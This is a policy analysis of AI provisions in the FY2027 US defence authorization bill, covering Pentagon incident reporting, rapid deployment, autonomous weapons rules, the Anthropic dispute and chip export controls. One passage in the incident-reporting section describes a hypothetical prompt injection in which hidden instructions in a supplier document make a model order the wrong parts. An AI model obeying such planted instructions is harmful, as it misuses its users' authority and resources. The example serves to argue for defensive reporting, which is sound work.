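The full Senate had still not passed its bill in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. Because most senators had not had a chance to amend the bill on the floor, the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services Committees had unusual influence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated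 6 October, to those four people.

The December text is a new bill rather than an amended H.R. 8800, so it does not automatically include the voter-identification bill that the House had arranged to attach to H.R. 8800. None of its nine division titles mentions voting. This may make the text easier for Democrats to accept.

The table shows the main AI measures and the latest stage at which each one clearly appeared.

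| Measure | Who proposed it | Latest clear stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents inside the Pentagon | Both Armed Services Committees | Passed the House in July |
| Rapid deployment of AI models | House cyber subcommittee | Subcommittee draft, May |
| New policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems | House cyber subcommittee | House floor, July |
| Reporting by the largest AI suppliers | Senate Armed Services Committee | Senate committee bill, June |
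| Changes to the Pentagon's joint AI research | Rep. Pat Harrigan | Offered in June; no section with its heading in the research title of the December text |
| Trial of data security tools for AI | Not in the House subcommittee's draft | December text, section 234 |
| Intelligence authorisation | The two intelligence committees | December text, Division F |
| Tracking of exported AI chips | Supporters of the Chip Security Act | December text |
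| Congressional control of chip exports | Supporters of the AI Overwatch Act | December text |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Supporters of the MATCH Act | December text, softened |

### Recording failures inside the Pentagon

The incident-reporting programme was section 1501 in the cyber subcommittee's draft, which the House Armed Services Committee published as *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would require the Pentagon to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities that arise when it develops, tests, buys or uses a system. The programme would go into title 10 of the US Code, the permanent body of military law, so Congress would not have to renew it each year.

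Suppose an army depot uses a model to process suppliers' documents. One document contains hidden instructions that cause the model to order 4,000 of the wrong part. The depot's staff notice and cancel the order. Without a reporting system, they might tell nobody else, and a navy office with the same model would remain vulnerable to the same attack. A central record would let analysts see that the navy office uses the same model and warn it before anyone exploited the flaw there.

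Such a record is useful only if people fill it in. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a federal aviation safety system get some protection from penalties, which is one reason they use it. If the Pentagon counted AI reports against the unit that sent them, units would send fewer. If the definition of a "covered" incident required actual harm, it would exclude the depot's cancelled order, even though the programme should collect warnings like this that come before any harm is done.

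Pentagon staff can tell when a model has given a strange answer, but not when somebody has copied its weights from the developer's servers. Section 1634 of the Senate committee's bill, which Senators Banks and Gillibrand later turned into a separate bill, would make the largest suppliers report such thefts, so it and the internal programme work best together. The internal programme looks more likely to survive, because both committees proposed a version and it puts no duty on companies.

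### Faster approval and the time that tests take

Section 1512 of the subcommittee's draft would direct the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to create a framework for "rapid onboarding, security, authorization, deployment, and governance" of AI. The framework would cover systems on the department's enterprise platforms, the shared services many staff use to access AI.

The same official is already in charge of the assessment framework that section 1533 of the FY2026 act requires by June 2027. That framework is meant to find out whether models are good enough, while the proposed one would exist mainly to get them into use quickly.

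Slow testing can make the Pentagon less safe as well as less up to date. If a full assessment takes ten weeks and a developer replaces its model every eight, testers will finish their work on each version two weeks after its successor appears. The Pentagon must then either keep the old version, which may lack fixes for known security flaws, or adopt one that it has not fully tested.

A sensible framework would divide the tests by speed and purpose. The department could run several thousand automated checks on a new version overnight and, if the results were no worse than before, let staff use it to summarise documents. Testers would then spend their ten weeks on the uses where a mistake could kill someone. Section 1533 already provides a basis for this, because it requires the depth of an assessment to match the risk.

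As the committee summarises it, the draft does not make quick approval depend on a later assessment. Congress could add a sentence to do this, for example by making every rapid approval lapse after six months unless the model passes the assessment for its intended use. Otherwise a temporary approval could become permanent simply because thousands of people had come to rely on the model.

Having one official lead both efforts should keep the two frameworks from contradicting each other. But a single office, under a defence secretary who favours speed, would also settle most conflicts between speed and testing. Congress would have more reason to trust those decisions if a second office, such as the one that runs operational tests of weapons, had to approve skipping any test of a high-risk system.

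Other parts of the bills also favour speed. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to remove bureaucracy from software buying, and its summary refers to establishing a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The House adopted an amendment by Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, that calls for a strategy to spread AI across the Pentagon and the defence industry. The strategy would include a list of barriers to adoption, and testing will probably be among them.

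### Rules for AI that influences the use of force

By contrast, section 1513 of the House subcommittee's draft would make the Pentagon update its policies on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. (It is unrelated to section 1513 of the FY2026 act, which covers security standards for contractors.) Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review many such weapons before the department develops or fields them.

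The House proposal would cover weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and also AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force, even when a person gives the final order. The addition is important because a person's approval can mean very little. If software recommends 300 targets in 12 hours and one officer has to approve them all, the officer has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. That may be enough to catch an obvious mistake, but not to check whether a building marked as a barracks is now a school.

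The new policies would have to cover approval, oversight, testing, human involvement and auditability (keeping records that let investigators reconstruct a decision). They would also have to provide for "rapid revalidation", or quick retesting. A developer's update can change how a targeting system behaves without the military changing anything, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

Congress would choose what the rules cover and leave the Pentagon to write them. The rules would have to include a requirement on human involvement, but the Pentagon could decide that 2.4 minutes is enough. A fixed minimum time would be hard to write into law because a ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds, while planners choosing the next day's targets have hours. The Pentagon could set different minimums for the two cases and publish them.

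The House adopted an amendment by André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, that would require, as far as practicable, a public, unclassified summary of each of the Pentagon's twice-yearly reports on its policy for these systems. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments, shows that the amendment passed by voice vote in a package that also dealt with seafood and cut flowers. Such a package gets at most 40 minutes of debate, so the vote is weak evidence of how strongly members support the amendment.

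### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic let the military use its models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged that label in court.

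The Pentagon's main argument was that a software supplier should not be able to forbid an operation allowed by both the laws Congress makes and the elected leaders who direct the armed forces. A more practical version of this argument is that a commander who builds a defence around a model needs to know that it will still work in an emergency the contract's drafters did not foresee.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that the law does not yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible. An agency can legally buy many kinds of data about people's movements and purchases. Analysts could never study that data for the whole population, but a model could combine it into a profile of almost everyone.

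Testing could help to resolve the disagreement about weapons, because it can show how often a model mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. But it cannot settle whether the government should be free to profile its own citizens, and a perfectly accurate model would make that profiling more worrying.

The Pentagon is right that one company's contract is a poor place to set policy for the armed forces. By May the department had agreements with eight other suppliers, so Anthropic could withhold its own model but not stop the military from pursuing the same uses with another. That does not justify punishing Anthropic. The law behind the label is meant to address the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system or use it to spy. A supplier that openly states what it will not sell poses a different problem, which the department can solve by buying from another supplier. Using the label this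 way may also discourage other suppliers from raising doubts about their models.

A statute could settle the dispute over weapons and surveillance that the contract could not, because it would apply to whichever model the Pentagon bought. The House's section on autonomous systems concerns the use of force, so it would address some of the dispute about weapons but not surveillance. Gillibrand's June bill came closer because it would restrict both. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between lawmakers and the Pentagon. That disagreement may make Congress more willing to consider such limits.

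### Protecting data, weights and networks

Section 234 of the December House text would set up a pilot programme on "automated data security posture management technologies" for AI systems. Such products scan an organisation's storage for sensitive files, check who can open them and warn staff about any that are too exposed.

AI makes such mistakes more serious. For example, a personnel office might connect a chatbot to its shared folders so that staff can ask about leave and pay. If one folder contains medical records and an old setting lets every program on the network read it, anyone may be able to get a colleague's diagnosis by asking the chatbot. Few people would have found the folder on their own. A scanner could find it before the office switches the chatbot on.

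The pilot's software could also find a copy of a model's weights that an engineer had left on a poorly protected server. But it would not necessarily stop an employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, and it is not designed to recognise poisoned training data.

A pilot also places no requirements on the rest of the department. In July the House adopted an amendment by Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, that would end every pilot in the bill within two years unless it had an earlier end date. If the amendment became law in December 2026, the data security pilot would have to finish by December 2028. Two years is probably long enough to compare a few products if officials start promptly and measure how many exposed files each product finds and how many false alarms it raises.

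Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a more ambitious amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have rewritten the part of the FY2019 defence act that set up the Pentagon's joint AI research. The department's chief AI officer would have led the work, including protecting model weights and studying a possible Pentagon-led AGI project.

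That study would have examined a project like the hypothetical government one in Darin LaHood's 2025 bill, which Congress dropped from the final FY2026 act. The case for studying the idea is that a private company may be unable to keep the weights of an extremely powerful model from a determined foreign state, while the Pentagon has guarded buildings, cleared staff and isolated networks. But private companies have most of the researchers and computing power, and a secret project would be harder for outside experts to check. A study could set out these problems without committing anyone to the project.

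Harrigan's amendment would add a section at the end of the bill's part on research programmes. That part of the December text has no section with the same heading. Negotiators sometimes move a provision or adopt only part of it, so some of his language could survive elsewhere, but the amendment as he wrote it seems unlikely to become law in this bill.

The two committees also disagreed about who should be in charge of cybersecurity more broadly. The House subcommittee's draft would direct the defence secretary to review the department's overlapping cyber responsibilities and reorganise them as needed. The Senate committee would create an Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks, who would also be the department's chief information officer and the secretary's principal cyber adviser. This matters for AI companies because the chief information officer suspended the second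 phase of the contractor certification programme in July. Under the Senate plan, one person would both run the department's networks and advise the secretary on threats to them, which should make it clearer who is responsible when a security rule is late.

Two of the floor amendments could affect the companies that supply or host the Pentagon's AI:

- Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, wants the Pentagon to refuse contracts to providers that tell organisations in countries of concern about software flaws in advance.
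- Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, wants contractors that are critical to military operations to report Chinese-linked hardware, software or firmware on covered networks within 72 hours of finding it.

Ogles's amendment addresses software makers' common practice of telling security firms about a flaw before publishing the repair, so that the firms can prepare defences. If one of those firms is in China, the Chinese government may learn of the flaw while American systems are still exposed. The ban would be easy to justify for a flaw in a program that runs a frontier model, but it would also stop some legitimate firms from protecting their customers.

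The definition in Begich's amendment is a problem because a cloud company with 100,000 servers might find a Chinese-made component in almost any of them, without any evidence of tampering. If each component required a report, the Pentagon would receive so many reports that the few dangerous devices would be hard to find. Limiting the duty to devices that can send data or accept remote commands would make the reports more useful.

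The House also asked for a report on AI-powered attacks, scams and fraud against military bases and personnel, including how adversaries use AI for surveillance and targeting. Basumallik and colleagues list procurement, autonomous weapons and adversaries' AI among the subjects of the FY2027 drafts.

The December text has a division for the intelligence agencies, and the congressional committees that oversee them had earlier approved changes to AI testing and to the NSA's AI security centre. The FY2026 act set no deadline for the NSA's guidance on protecting advanced AI, and negotiators could use this division to add one.

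### How a chip could report its location

Export controls on chips affect frontier AI less directly than tests or security standards do, but they may affect who can build it more. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying through companies in other countries.

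The Chip Security Act is meant to catch this. Before exporting the most advanced chips, their makers would have to equip each chip with a way to verify its location. They would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learn that a chip is somewhere it should not be. The December text contains "new requirements for businesses to track their chips", according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

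One method relies on the time a message takes to travel. Suppose a company exports chips to a data centre in Singapore. A trusted server nearby sends one of the chips a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, which proves that the reply comes from that chip. The server measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signals have travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from a chip there would take at least about 26 milliseconds over cable, however good the connection.

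A fast reply to this check is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a distant chip cannot reply faster than its signal can travel. A slow reply calls for another attempt or an inspection, since a busy network can delay the reply and make a chip look further away than it is. The owner does not have to reveal what the chip is computing. The check only produces information, so it need not include a "kill switch" that could turn the chip off, which is the feature that worries foreign customers most.

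Smugglers could also keep the chips offline, and the exporter would know only that the chips had stopped responding. If they managed to extract a chip's secret key, they could leave a small computer in Singapore to respond in its place. Both methods take effort, and the first would give investigators a list of missing chips, whereas at present a smuggled chip may go unnoticed for years.

Location checks also cannot help when the chips never move. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia and train a model there over the internet. The December text would separately make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The department had already issued a rule covering some remote access, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).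 A statute would make it harder for this administration or a later one to withdraw the requirement in exchange for concessions from China.

### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, which the administration now controls almost entirely. It would also bar sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which the administration allows Nvidia to sell to China case by case.

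If Trump signed the bill on 20 December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until 20 June 2028. By then Blackwell would have been announced more than four years earlier, and Chinese companies might want its successors much more. The ban also leaves the older H200 available. If one Blackwell had the computing power of three H200s, a Chinese developer with licences for 30,000 H200s would have the equivalent of 10,000 Blackwells. Congress's new power over exports could therefore matter more in the long run than the ban. That power will be weaker if Congress has to block a sale by joint resolution, as it does with foreign arms deals, because the president can veto such a resolution.

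The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. Controls on Nvidia's products would achieve little if China could manufacture enough advanced chips itself. American companies make some of the necessary equipment, but so do companies in allied countries, above all the Netherlands. If those countries did not join an American ban, its main effect would be to shift sales to their companies.

The Act would push those allies to restrict more of their equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld quote Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, as saying that the December version is softer than the original. That version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. Many foreign machines contain American parts or software, so the ban would apply to companies outside the United States. This method is powerful,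 but allies resent it, and it gives their companies a reason to replace American components.

Soon after the three measures moved towards the defence bill, China's government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia has long argued that losing American chips encourages Chinese developers to support domestic suppliers such as Huawei. That is a serious long-term drawback, but in the next few years a shortage of good chips would still slow those developers, because Huawei cannot quickly make enough to replace the ones they would lose.

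### Why these measures got further than the GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Congress considered a milder restriction, the GAIN AI Act, for the FY2026 defence bill. Chipmakers would have had to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other adversaries. If American companies wanted 100,000 chips and Nvidia could make 120,000, the rule would have stopped it from exporting more than 20,000 to those countries.

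Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* says that the measure passed as a Senate amendment but was not in the House bill. Microsoft, a very large chip buyer, supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Negotiators left it out of the final act.

The 2026 measures have made progress despite being stricter, helped by a much better start in committee. By July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with significant support from both parties. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that Senate leaders also planned to include them in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's manager prepares for the floor. GAIN AI, by contrast, was in only one chamber's defence bill, which made it easier to drop.

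Faisal reports that Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to let the three measures into the defence bill, and that his was the final approval needed. His committee has jurisdiction over export controls. The need for committee leaders' consent had also helped to keep preemption of state AI laws out of the FY2026 act.

Politics also made the controls more attractive to both parties. In September, Senate Democrats used Trump's meeting with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, to press him on the issue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Democrats could support the controls as a check on Trump, while many Republicans already wanted tighter limits on China.

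According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the measures gained momentum as lawmakers examined China's access to chips after revelations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with a former executive at Megaspeed. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not shared sensitive information, and the House Intelligence Committee was due to question him in private on 10 December.

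The scandal probably helped with timing more than substance, since the three bills already had broad committee support. It could still affect the final vote, because few members will want to explain why they removed limits on Nvidia's sales that week. The AI testing and reporting measures lack similar pressure, so negotiators who need to shorten the bill could drop them while attracting much less attention.
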